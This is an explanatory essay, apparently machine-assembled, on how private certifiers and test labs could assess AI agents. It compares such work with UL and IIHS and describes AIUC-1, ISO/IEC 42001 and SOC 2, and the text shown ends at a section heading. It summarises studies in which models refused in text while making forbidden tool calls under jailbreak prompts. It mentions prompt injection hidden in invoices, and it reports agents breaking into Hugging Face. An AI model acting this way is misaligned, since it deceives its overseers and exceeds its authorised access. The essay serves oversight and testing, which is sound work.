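# Private standards bodies and certification labs as independent testers of AI agents

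## What it means to certify an AI agent

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a defined thing meets a standard, which is a written set of requirements for judging a product or an organisation. Buyers and regulators have long relied on certificates for goods such as radio transmitters and energy-saving appliances, and private bodies issue many of them. Private companies now also sell standards, tests and certificates for AI agents, including a private standard called AIUC-1. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists laws in California and Connecticut under which the state can approve private testers. Whether such a body can certify agents well enough to count as an independent tester depends on what the work involves, and agents are less familiar things to certify than household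 appliances.

### An agent that pays invoices

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and using tools, with limited human review between steps. A tool is any software function the system can call, such as a database search or a bank transfer. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more its instructions leave open, the more directly it affects the world, the more it works towards goals and the further ahead it plans. They give the example of a procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without anyone approving the steps in between. They consider a conventional audit of the model enough for a program at the low end of the scale, such as one that scores an application for a human who then decides.

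The example from here on is a purchasing agent that can also release payments. It works in the accounts department of a mid-sized company, where invoices arrive by email. The agent reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details, looks up the order, and pays if it agrees with the invoice. If it doesn't agree, the agent should hold the invoice and pass it to a clerk. The agent has credentials for the mailbox, the ordering system and the bank, and no human looks at payments below a limit of, say, 5,000 dollars before they go out. The company that built the agent is the developer, and the company that uses it is the deployer.

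The agent might pay the same invoice twice, or pay a forged one with a fraudster's bank details. It might follow an instruction that somebody hid in an invoice. It might also split a large bill into smaller payments that each fall under the limit.

### Testing words and testing actions

Safety tests of language models have mostly checked whether a model declines a harmful request in its reply. For the purchasing agent, that is not enough, because it could refuse in words and still spend the money. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six leading models of early 2026 mock tools in finance and five other regulated fields, then pressed them to misuse the tools, mostly with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training. A fixed program checked every tool call against rules about what the model must not do. All six models sometimes declined in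 text while making the forbidden call. Instructing the models to check authorisation before calling any tool made forbidden calls rarer in all six, but 219 cases of refusing in text and acting anyway remained in roughly 4,500 runs. GPT-5.2 did worst. When its instructions encouraged it to use tools, four in five of its refusals came with a forbidden call.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave models each harmful request in three forms: in plain chat, with tools available, and with both tools and jailbreak-style wording. Depending on the model, between 10 and 52 percent of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools, even without the jailbreak-style wording. The tools included a wire transfer, and one scoring rule flagged calls that left a required approval field empty or filled it with a phrase like "skip_approval".

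Both teams used simulated tools and adversarial requests, and the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested were small or already dated. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a purchasing agent on a current model would misdirect money. The studies are stronger evidence that a tester who reads only an agent's replies will miss some of the worst failures. Counting only bad actions can also mislead. Command R 7B made the fewest unsafe calls of the five models, but it called a tool for only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. An agent can avoid wrong payments by never paying anyone, so a useful test also has to record whether it does its ordinary job.

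Cartagena and Teixeira ran some of their trials with separate software between the model and its tools, which blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, but less personal data ended up in their replies. A certifier who tested only the model would have missed that improvement. Certification therefore needs to cover the model together with its tools, its permissions and the controls around it, including a payment limit that holds whatever the model attempts.

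A certificate's scope is the agent version, tools, permissions and uses it covers. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to apply only within such a scope, and they want the tester to reassess when the developer releases a new version of the model. Suppose a certifier has examined the purchasing agent with a limit of 5,000 dollars and a fixed list of suppliers. If the deployer then raises the limit to 50,000 dollars, or the developer replaces the underlying model, the certificate no longer covers the agent in use.

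### The jobs inside "independent testing"

The term "independent testing" covers several different jobs. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes them, and the distinctions apply fairly well to AI agents.

| Job | What it involves | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Setting the requirements | "Pay no invoice without a matching order" |
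| Running the tests | Measuring behaviour by a set procedure | Sending in forged and duplicate invoices and recording every payment the agent attempts |
| Examining records (an audit) | Gathering documents and logs and judging them against the requirements | Reading three months of payment logs and checking who can change the limit |
| Issuing the certificate | Reviewing the evidence, deciding, and making a formal statement | Stating that this version, with these tools and this limit, meets the standard |
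| Accreditation | Checking that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial | Inspecting the certifier's staff, methods and past decisions |

A test provides information, not a verdict. Its report may be used to support a certificate or the developer's own claims, or may not be used at all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes the same distinction in AI law: safety tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) produce evidence about what a model does, while audit, certification and accreditation check a claim, the person making it, or the assessor. So when a company announces that outsiders have "tested" its agent, a buyer still doesn't know whether anyone has judged the results against a standard.

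Each job can also fail even when the others are done well. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a standard for a coffee pot that covers the electrical safety of the cord but leaves out the heating element. The pot could still start a fire, even if the laboratory is honest and the certificate genuine. A standard for the purchasing agent would have the same defect if it covered the privacy of supplier data at length but left out payments. An accreditor wouldn't necessarily catch the omission, because it assesses the certifier and its work rather than the agent.

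One organisation may hold several of these jobs at once. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, allows an assessor to own the scheme it assesses under. Kalkar and colleagues would separate the jobs, so that whoever applies the rules neither sets them nor polices itself.

### Who is doing the assessing

In a self-assessment, the developer tests its own purchasing agent and declares that it meets the standard. In a customer assessment, the deployer tries the agent out before buying it. Only a third-party assessment, done by someone who is independent of the developer and has no interest in using the agent, can end in a certificate.

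Whether an assessment is independent depends on who controls the assessor. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control is still carrying out a self-assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors because in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessing team and chooses which OpenAI employees they may speak to. Such terms don't necessarily make an assessor a hired consultant, but they give the assessed company some of the control on which the definition depends.

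Carnahan and Phelps think a supplier's own declaration of compliance is reasonable where a failure would do little harm and where penalties or recalls can deal with bad products. ANSI, the body that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, gives high risk from non-compliance as one reason to bring in a third party. A declaration is probably enough for an agent that drafts reminders to suppliers, but the case for outside scrutiny is much stronger for an agent that moves money on its own. For now, AI rules lean heavily towards self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counted 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice.

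### Five conditions for an independent tester

According to Carnahan and Phelps, the value of any assessment depends on the assessor's competence, consistency and impartiality, and on the quality of the standard. Assessing AI agents requires a somewhat longer list of conditions, mainly because the companies being tested hold most of the evidence. The assessor needs competence, access to evidence, independence from the tested company's money and influence, and freedom to report bad findings, and there must be consequences when a product fails. The following sections judge private bodies by these five conditions.

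To test the purchasing agent competently, a certifier needs to know how language models fail and how invoice fraud works. It also needs tests that measure what they are meant to measure, since even a skilfully run test can measure the wrong thing. Kalkar and colleagues find that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, says that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents together, adds so many sources of variation that the result is "a mess".

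Testers have difficulty getting the evidence they need because it is split between two companies. The developer knows how it built and configured the agent, while the deployer has the payment logs and any complaints collected from suppliers. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting testers report "insufficient evidence" as a proper finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding evidence.

Besides money, access to AI companies' models can threaten a tester's independence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. But according to NPR, it has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

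Freedom to report means that the company may respond to a bad finding, correct the fault and ask for a retest, but may not suppress the finding. The consequences can include the certifier withdrawing the certificate, a regulator stepping in, an insurer raising its price, or the deployer refusing to buy. *Closing the AI Trust Gap (2026)*, which argues for independent certification, concedes that a certificate may change nothing if buyers don't care about it, and that labels in other industries have been effective because of the surrounding market and the law.

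### The case for private testers and the case against

Demand for outside testers rose in 2026 because agents kept acting beyond what anyone had authorised. In the most notorious case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their labs. Six companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to use an external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI has since signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

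One argument for giving this work to private bodies is speed. Kalkar and colleagues cite a figure that leading developers release a new model about every two months, and a certificate that covers one version goes out of date just as quickly. A private laboratory can change its methods or hire a specialist in invoice fraud without waiting for a legislature to approve the funding. It can also pay that specialist something closer to what an AI company would offer. Kalkar and colleagues mention salary caps and funding limits as reasons to shield the supervisor of private testers from government constraints, and these limits would presumably be a bigger problem for a state laboratory that had to do the testing itself. Outside evaluators also bring specialised knowledge, in biology or hacking for instance, and think of tests that a developer's own staff may not. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* points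 out that the large developers already produce evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records, which would give certifiers a starting point. These arguments rest mostly on reasoning about incentives, and a trial in which a private and a public laboratory tested the same agent would be better evidence.

Private testers, however, depend on their clients. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that most third-party audits of algorithms today come from organisations that the audited company pays. A developer who can choose among certifiers can look for a lenient one, which gives certifiers who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*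 (2026) that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A weak certificate for the purchasing agent might be worse than none if it led the deployer to stop checking the payments.

Moving the work into government would solve only part of this problem. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A public laboratory would have to recruit from the same small pool. Testers can also be paid well without being chosen by the client. Kalkar and colleagues, who strongly criticize the present arrangement, would keep private testers but have companies pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would then assign the tester and pay the bill. They don't expect companies to set this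 up voluntarily, so they call for a law requiring them to pay.

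## How product safety certification works and where agents differ

Private testing of electrical goods in the United States began more than 130 years ago with money from fire insurers. In 1892 the insurers of the coming World's Fair in Chicago considered refusing to cover it, because builders were running miles of untried electrical wiring through halls of jute and plaster. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, and wrote the policies based partly on his inspections. In 1894 he founded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL ("underwriter" is another word for an insurer). His backers were fire insurers and some makers of electrical equipment, according to UL's authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016).

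The insurers who backed the laboratory had good reason to want accurate results. They had to pay when a faulty switch set a building on fire, so a laboratory that passed bad switches would have cost them money. One that failed good switches would have led them to turn away customers whose buildings were safe. A manufacturer, by contrast, gains from a pass whether or not the product is safe.

This incentive applies only to losses that insurers pay for. UL's first official report, in March 1894, dealt with asbestos paper. Merrill confirmed that it was fireproof but rejected it as an insulating material. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that UL and other fire-prevention experts later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. It proved deadly to people who inhaled it. Fire insurers didn't pay for lung disease and had little reason to look for it. Similarly, an insurer that covered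 wrong payments by the purchasing agent would care more about forged invoices than about leaked supplier data.

### How a toaster gets the UL mark

A company that wants to put the UL mark on a new toaster has to meet UL's standard for household cooking appliances, which covers how they are built and how they perform in tests. Under the procedure UL developed in its first decades, the maker files a description of the product and UL decides how many samples it needs. Engineers then test the samples under conditions the toaster could meet in use, including harsh ones that show where it breaks down. In 1916 the work took a month on average, and about half of all products passed. The maker paid whether or not the product passed, so UL's fee didn't depend on the result. UL also refused to act as consulting engineer for products that failed, which kept it from later judging repairs it had designed.

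Good samples show only that the design is sound. The maker might switch to a cheaper cord a year later, so UL keeps checking the factory. The *Follow up Service Terms* (2024) of UL Solutions, the company that now does the testing, commit any maker that uses the mark to these inspections and their fees. At the first inspection, according to UL Solutions, an inspector compares the toasters coming off the line that day with the original certification requirements. Later visits are normally unannounced, according to UL Solutions (2023). The inspector picks random samples of products that carry the mark or are about to, and checks that the factory has calibrated its instruments. If something doesn't conform, UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance requirements* (2023) provides for a "variation notice". A maker that doesn't correct the fault can lose the right to use the mark.

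Withdrawing the mark is an effective punishment only if other makers can't use it without permission. UL Solutions (2025) warned of switchboards with genuine UL labels that it had never authorised for any product, and advised owners to take them out of service. UL Solutions (2026) gave a similar warning about fire extinguishers that it had never evaluated.

The mark also applies only to an exact design. UL certified one kind of fire-door lock with a fixed three-quarter-inch latch, but UL Solutions has warned that the certification doesn't cover versions with a half-inch or adjustable latch. It doesn't cover changes made after the sale either. IAEI Magazine's *UL Question Corner* explains that the mark means the product complied when it left the factory, and that only a new evaluation by UL can establish whether a modified product still complies.

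### What the government adds

UL is private, but the law creates some of the demand for its certificates. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, requires employers to use approved versions of many kinds of equipment. Its rules originally named or implied only two certifiers, UL and Factory Mutual. According to OSHA, other laboratories said this cost them business, and OSHA opened the work to any laboratory that could qualify. It now recognises them through its Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory programme.

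eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* lists the conditions for recognition by OSHA. A laboratory must have trained staff and suitable equipment for each type of product, inspect factory production, and check how companies use its mark. It must also be completely independent of the makers and sellers of the products it tests, and of the employers who have to use them. OSHA examines the application, visits the laboratory if necessary, and publishes a preliminary finding for public comment. Recognition lasts five years and covers only the types of product named in OSHA's letter. The laboratory pays the full cost of OSHA's reviews and audits.

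OSHA also sets requirements for the standards themselves. Most must be developed through a process that considers the views of industry, users, consumers and government, or have an equivalent national designation. If a laboratory changes its pass mark, it must give OSHA data showing that the new standard is at least as effective. This helps prevent certifiers from lowering their standards to attract clients. A private certifier of purchasing agents has no comparable duty unless a law or contract imposes one.

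However, the rule doesn't stop a manufacturer from choosing and paying its laboratory. Complete independence here means that the manufacturer doesn't own or control the laboratory, which can still worry about losing a client to a rival. OSHA's main defence is to audit and assess the laboratories (OSHA, 2024) and remove those that fall short. In 2008 it removed Applied Research Laboratories, as ISHN reported in *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008). The case shows that OSHA will use the sanction, but not that it catches most poor laboratories.

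### From insurers' bureau to listed company

UL has worked for more than a century under a client-pays arrangement, in which the tested company chooses and pays its tester. In 1917 it separated its finances from the national board of fire insurers and concentrated on testing for manufacturers, who paid it fees. The board had worried about being drawn into lawsuits over test results, and Merrill wanted UL to be free of what outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda.

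Insurers still had influence over UL, though. Councils of outside experts, many of them prominent insurance men, had the authority to review and approve UL's findings, and a manager of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938. Because manufacturers supplied the money but people who answered to insurers helped make the decisions, UL's early reputation is weaker evidence for client-pays testing than it first appears.

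In 2012 the non-profit Underwriters Laboratories moved its testing business into a for-profit company. Since 2022 there have been three organisations, which UL Research Institutes' *Our History* calls the UL enterprise. UL Solutions tests and certifies for profit, the non-profit UL Standards & Engagement writes standards, and UL Research Institutes does research. UL Solutions went public in April 2024. According to its preliminary prospectus (UL Solutions, 2024), UL Standards & Engagement, until then its only owner, was selling 28 million shares, and UL Solutions would receive none of the proceeds. Those shares were roughly a seventh of the company, based on the total of about 201 million in the *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026).

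Outside shareholders now gain when UL Solutions wins more clients or spends less on each inspection. They would also lose heavily if buyers stopped trusting the mark, but that damage would take years to appear, while fees arrive at once. The split gave standard-writing and testing to different organisations, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend for AI, but it left the standards body with a financial stake in the testing company. UL Solutions also sells AI advisory services, which it mentioned in the release announcing AI certification under a new set of requirements called UL 3115 (UL Solutions, 2025). It does not allow consultancy for certain medical-device clients.

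None of this proves that the inspectors have become more lenient. To find out, a researcher would need to compare failure rates, or fires caused by certified products, before and after the changes.

### Crash tests without the maker's consent

For cars, insurers still pay the tester. More than 100 insurance companies fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), each in proportion to the premiums it collects. Together they write 94 percent of private car liability insurance in the United States by premium, according to IIHS-HLDI's *Membership*. IIHS buys the cars for its own crash tests from dealers, according to its *About our tests*. It therefore doesn't need the maker's permission to crash a car or publish the result. Makers reimburse IIHS for the vehicle only when they request a test outside its regular schedule.

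In its best-known test, a car traveling at 40 miles an hour hits a barrier with 40 percent of its front width. Engineers measure how far the wreckage has pushed into the cabin, read the dummy's sensors and study its movement. They then rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

Under IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), an established maker can submit its own results for some ratings, with video and sensor data for IIHS to check. The driver-side rating in IIHS's *2025 Tesla Model 3*, for example, is based on a crash test that Tesla conducted. IIHS publishes summary measures and destroys the detailed data once it has settled the rating. A maker without a track record has to leave nearly all the tests to IIHS. Makers presumably report their results honestly because IIHS could buy the same car and repeat the crash.

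### Whether the ratings predict deaths

IIHS compared its ratings with 14 years of crash data and found that drivers of cars rated good in the original 40 percent test were 46 percent less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of cars rated poor. In the original side test, drivers of cars rated good were 70 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011) reports that the side-test comparison included only vehicles with side airbags, so the airbags alone can't explain the difference.

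Ratings from a later frontal test, in which a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, have a weaker link with deaths. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, controlled for driver age and sex and vehicle type and weight, among other factors. Drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. Cars rated marginal had no statistically significant advantage over those rated poor. When IIHS introduced this test in 2012, nearly all new cars already did well in the older frontal test, which probably left less room for improvement.

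All these figures come from IIHS, but crash ratings in general have some outside support. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity* reviews work by Lie and Tingvall on Euro NCAP, a European rating programme. They found that the risk of severe or fatal injury differed between vehicles with different ratings, while the risk of minor injury did not. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers*, however, found no association between IIHS side ratings and the deaths of adults in the back seat. Among passengers on the struck side, 58 percent died in cars with a good rating and 55 percent in cars with a poor one. Only 172 of these passengers were in rated vehicles, and the study looked only at fatal crashes, so it left out crashes that everyone survived. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a driver's rating applies to everyone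 in the car.

IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements made in response to its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024, at a cost to insurers of 600 million dollars. The calculation assumes that the share of cars with good ratings would not have risen without the tests. Regulation and ordinary competition would probably have raised it somewhat, so the estimate of lives saved is likely too high. There is much stronger evidence for the link between good ratings and driver survival.

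Manufacturers also build for the test. After IIHS began testing crashes on the driver's side of the front end in 2012, carmakers strengthened that side, but IIHS found that the improvements didn't always carry over to the passenger's side. It added a passenger-side test in 2017 and has replaced or dropped several other tests once almost every car passed. Developers of purchasing agents would also build for whatever the published test measures, so a standard for agents would need to be replaced regularly too.

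### The purchasing agent beside the toaster and the car

Certifying toasters and cars depends on several properties that people rarely notice because ordinary products have them. The purchasing agent only partly has some of them.

| Property | Toaster or car | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable design | Stays the same until the maker alters the design | Lacks it, unless someone freezes the model, instructions, tools and permissions |
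| Identical units | Near-copies with small factory faults | Has it in part: exact copies of the software, but a different setup at each customer |
| Known hazards | Fire, shock, common types of crash | Has it in part: familiar frauds, plus unforeseen uses of its tools |
| Repeatable tests | Same speed, barrier and dummy each time | Has it in part: the same invoice can lead to different actions |
| Visible failures | Something burns or someone is hurt | Has it in part: a wrong payment can look like a right one |
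| Loss data | Decades of claims and crash records | Lacks it |
| A tester can buy it | Yes, from a shop or dealer | Has it in part: the product on sale, but not a deployer's own setup |

Stability is already a problem in cars because their software changes after the sale. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated 14 systems that steer and keep a following distance while a human supervises. Eleven were rated poor and only one acceptable. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists Tesla's systems under software version 2023.7.10, which predates a December 2023 recall. Tesla's ratings therefore applied to software that was already out of date when IIHS published them.

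When a car's structure changes, engineers can often judge whether the change matters. IIHS sometimes extends a rating to a plug-in version of the same car after examining drawings and descriptions. That kind of review wouldn't work well for the purchasing agent. One new sentence in its instructions might change which invoices it pays, and a certifier couldn't reliably predict how from reading the sentence, so the certifier would have to run the tests again.

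The lack of loss data may be the more serious gap. The insurers behind IIHS pool claims and coverage records that go back to 1981 and represent about 85 percent of US private car liability premiums. Teoh and Monfort could calculate the risk of dying in a crash because police reports show how many drivers were in crashes and how many of them died. A certifier of purchasing agents would similarly need the number of wrong payments and the total number of payments, for both certified and uncertified agents. Deployers may have these figures for their own agents, but they have little reason to publish them, and insurance for agents is too new to have a long record of claims. Without such data, nobody can tell whether certified agents lose less money than uncertified ones.

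Testers also use claims and accident research to decide what to look for. IIHS chooses its tests using research into the crashes that cause the most injuries and deaths. Accountants can list known problems to test for in the purchasing agent, since people were forging invoices and billing twice long before computers. But the list won't be complete, because an agent can go wrong in far more ways than a toaster can. For instance, the purchasing agent has access to a mailbox and could send a supplier's bank details to a stranger, which a test of payments alone would miss.

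Some of the agent's failures would also be hard to see. If it pays a forged invoice, the real supplier may complain only weeks later. If it pays a genuine invoice twice and the supplier keeps quiet, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone checks the accounts. A certifier that waited for complaints would undercount both errors.

A tester could still copy part of the IIHS method by subscribing to the purchasing agent as an ordinary customer and connecting it to an invented company with its own mailbox, orders and bank account. This would test the product as sold, but not the permissions and payment limits at a particular deployer. IIHS controls the cars it buys, whereas an agent offered as an online service runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer could recognise the tester's account and, in principle, supply it with a more careful version. The tester also couldn't use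 this method before an agent goes on sale.

In other respects, an agent is easier to test than a toaster or a car. Each crash test destroys a car, but a tester can return the purchasing agent to its starting state and send it another invoice for little more than the cost of computing. Repeated testing partly makes up for the agent's variable behaviour. An error that occurs once in 500 invoices would probably not appear in a test of 50, but would appear about ten times in a test of 5,000. Cartagena and Teixeira ran thousands of trials with mock tools, far more than a crash laboratory could realistically run.

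Exact copies also help testers find what causes an agent's behavior. A tester can give two copies invoices that differ only in the bank details, and repeat the comparison until chance is an unlikely explanation for any difference in behavior. UL visits factories mainly to catch manufacturing defects, which copying software doesn't introduce. An agent's certifier instead needs to check that the deployed copy matches the one it tested, including its tools and permissions.

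A burnt toaster gives an investigator little evidence, but the software around the purchasing agent can record every instruction, tool call and payment. If those records are complete and unaltered, a certifier could use them to carry out an equivalent of the unannounced inspection. It could give a random sample of last month's invoices to a copy of the certified agent in a simulated accounts department, then compare the results with what the deployed agent did. One mismatch might be chance, but repeated mismatches would be a reason to investigate what had changed.

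## The standards and certificates now offered for AI agents

The developer of the purchasing agent could already buy several kinds of certificate. Some apply to a particular product, while others apply to the company and its procedures and can be earned without anyone testing the agent. A buyer who sees only a badge on the developer's website may have trouble telling which kind it is.

### Certifying the company

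ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation follows when it builds or uses AI. An accredited certification body audits the company in two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The auditors first review the documents and the design of the system, then assess how well it works in practice, including how the company manages AI risks. The certificate is valid for three years. At the pace Kalkar and colleagues cite, a leading AI company would release about 18 models in that time. The certificate can stay valid through all of those releases because it doesn't depend on how any of the models behaves.

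An auditor might ask the purchasing agent's developer who assessed the risk of forged invoices and who has to approve a new version. The answers are useful, but they don't show what the agent does with a forged invoice. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits companies under ISO/IEC 42001, says that the standard doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. Sensiba said this when announcing its move into agent certification, so it had a reason to point out the gap. But Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, draws the same distinction in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

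SOC 2 is a type of report in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and concern controls over information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). One form of the report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and another also covers whether they worked over a period of months. According to the AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, such reports help customers assess the risks of outsourcing a service. For the purchasing agent, the accountant might check that former employees lose access to the payment settings. Zeltser writes that SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents. One such risk is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads.

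The reliability of a SOC 2 report also depends on the accountant's work. The AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services, and says it will act against any auditors involved who broke professional standards, avoided peer review or had no licence. Zeltser thinks promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

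A buyer still has reason to care about the developer's procedures, because agents change often and a careless company can spoil a good one with its next update. But a buyer worried mainly about duplicate payments needs someone to test whether the agent makes them.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 applies to the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The audit firm Schellman (2026) says AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. It draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and on published catalogues of attacks against AI systems. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in six domains for the January 2026 version. The descriptions in the table follow arc42's *AIUC-1*, CompliancePoint's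 *What is AIUC-1* and a breakdown by the software vendor Aguardic. The examples apply them to the purchasing agent.

| Domain | What it deals with | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Use of data, limits on the agent's access, leaks between customers | One customer's agent reveals another customer's suppliers |
| Security | Attacks and unauthorised access | An invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the bank details |
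| Safety | Harmful or unintended actions, and fail-safes | The agent keeps paying after something has plainly gone wrong |
| Reliability | Consistent behaviour and recovery from errors | The agent loses its connection to the bank and pays again |
| Accountability | Logs, human oversight, plans for failures | Nobody can say who raised the payment limit |
| Society | Misuse for cyber-attacks or catastrophic harm | Little direct bearing on invoices |

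Some of the controls are mandatory and others optional. Aguardic counts seven requirements under data and privacy, all mandatory, and nine under security, some mandatory and some optional. It also notes that software can enforce some requirements automatically, while others call for documents and procedures. Two agents with the same certificate may therefore have met somewhat different requirements, and may have been certified on different kinds of evidence.

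The logging requirement, E015, is mandatory for every agent. According to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *E015 Log model activity*, the company must keep logs of the system's processes, actions and outputs, where permitted, so that people can investigate incidents and explain what the system did. The core of the requirement covers capturing and storing the logs. To show that it captures enough, the company can typically submit a screenshot of its logging code or settings, or sample entries with timestamps, inputs, outputs and user actions. For storage, it can submit a screenshot showing how long it keeps the logs, who can view them and how it masks personal data.

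Protection against tampering is only a supplemental part of E015, so the purchasing agent's developer could meet the core requirement with logs that its own engineers can edit. A company that wants this protection may, for instance, use storage that nobody can overwrite or add cryptographic fingerprints that reveal later changes. aiuc1.pages.dev's *Accountability*, an unofficial guide, mentions tamper-evident storage in its one-line summary of E015 but leaves out that it is supplemental, so a buyer who had read only the summary would think that E015 requires it.

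The typical evidence is also better at showing that logging is on than that the log is complete. A screenshot and a few sample entries wouldn't reveal a payment that never reached the log. An auditor could find the missing payment by comparing the log with the bank statement, but myctrl.tools doesn't list that comparison as typical evidence.

According to aiuc1.pages.dev, requirement E004, "Assign Accountability", requires the company to have a policy for approving changes, with named responsibilities, and to use code signing for software it puts into production. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to approved software so that the company can detect an unapproved version. This could help establish that the purchasing agent in use is the one the auditor saw. It wouldn't necessarily detect a customer raising the payment limit in a settings menu, because the signed code would remain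 the same.

Users must also know when they are dealing with an AI system. If the purchasing agent emails a supplier about a disputed bill, the supplier should be able to find out that an AI wrote the message. A tester can easily check this by writing to the agent and asking whether it is human.

The requirements on misuse allow weaker evidence. CompliancePoint paraphrases them as requiring a company to "implement or document" guardrails against use of the agent for cyber-attacks or catastrophic harm. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains, and he advises buyers to look at the specific testing behind those controls. For the purchasing agent, this is more worrying in the safety domain, because that domain covers actions the agent wasn't supposed to take.

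### From application to retest

Fin's own agent is certified, and its *AIUC-1 Certification* divides the process into scoping, evidence collection, technical testing and a final audit report. During scoping, the developer of the purchasing agent chooses an accredited auditor and decides which agent, tools and operating setting the certificate will cover.

The auditor then collects evidence, which Sensiba (2026) describes as a review of the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The British Standards Institution (BSI), another auditor for the scheme, calls its part the "Operational Controls Audit" and says it assesses the organisation's governance, policies, processes and controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Much of this work resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, except that the auditor can tie the questions to one product. AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Before it gave Sensiba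 full accreditation in November 2026, it observed the firm's audit of Cresta, which makes AI for customer service.

AIUC runs the technical tests, which according to Schellman involve thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. These are attempts to make the agent misbehave, such as an invoice with a hidden instruction. Fin also lists unsafe tool calls among the risks that matter for customer service agents, so the scheme covers what an agent does as well as what it writes. But many of the purchasing agent's likely errors involve no adversary. For example, an honest supplier might send the same bill twice, thinking the first email was lost. A buyer should ask whether AIUC tested such cases, since even a large number of simulated attacks wouldn't cover them.

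If the agent passes, AIUC issues the certificate. CompliancePoint estimates that a company with AI governance already in place may need five to ten weeks to get certified. That is quick for an audit, but a developer that always uses the newest model could still be about to replace the agent by the time it receives the certificate.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, while the full audit is annual. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and tells buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest. But if the developer replaced the model the day after a retest, the new version could run for almost three months before the next one, unless the developer reported the change and AIUC tested it early.

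KPMG, the first Big Four accounting firm to have a certified AI capability, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other companies that have gone through certification. Their participation shows that sellers of agents value the certificate, but it does not show that certified agents cause fewer losses.

### The accountants join in

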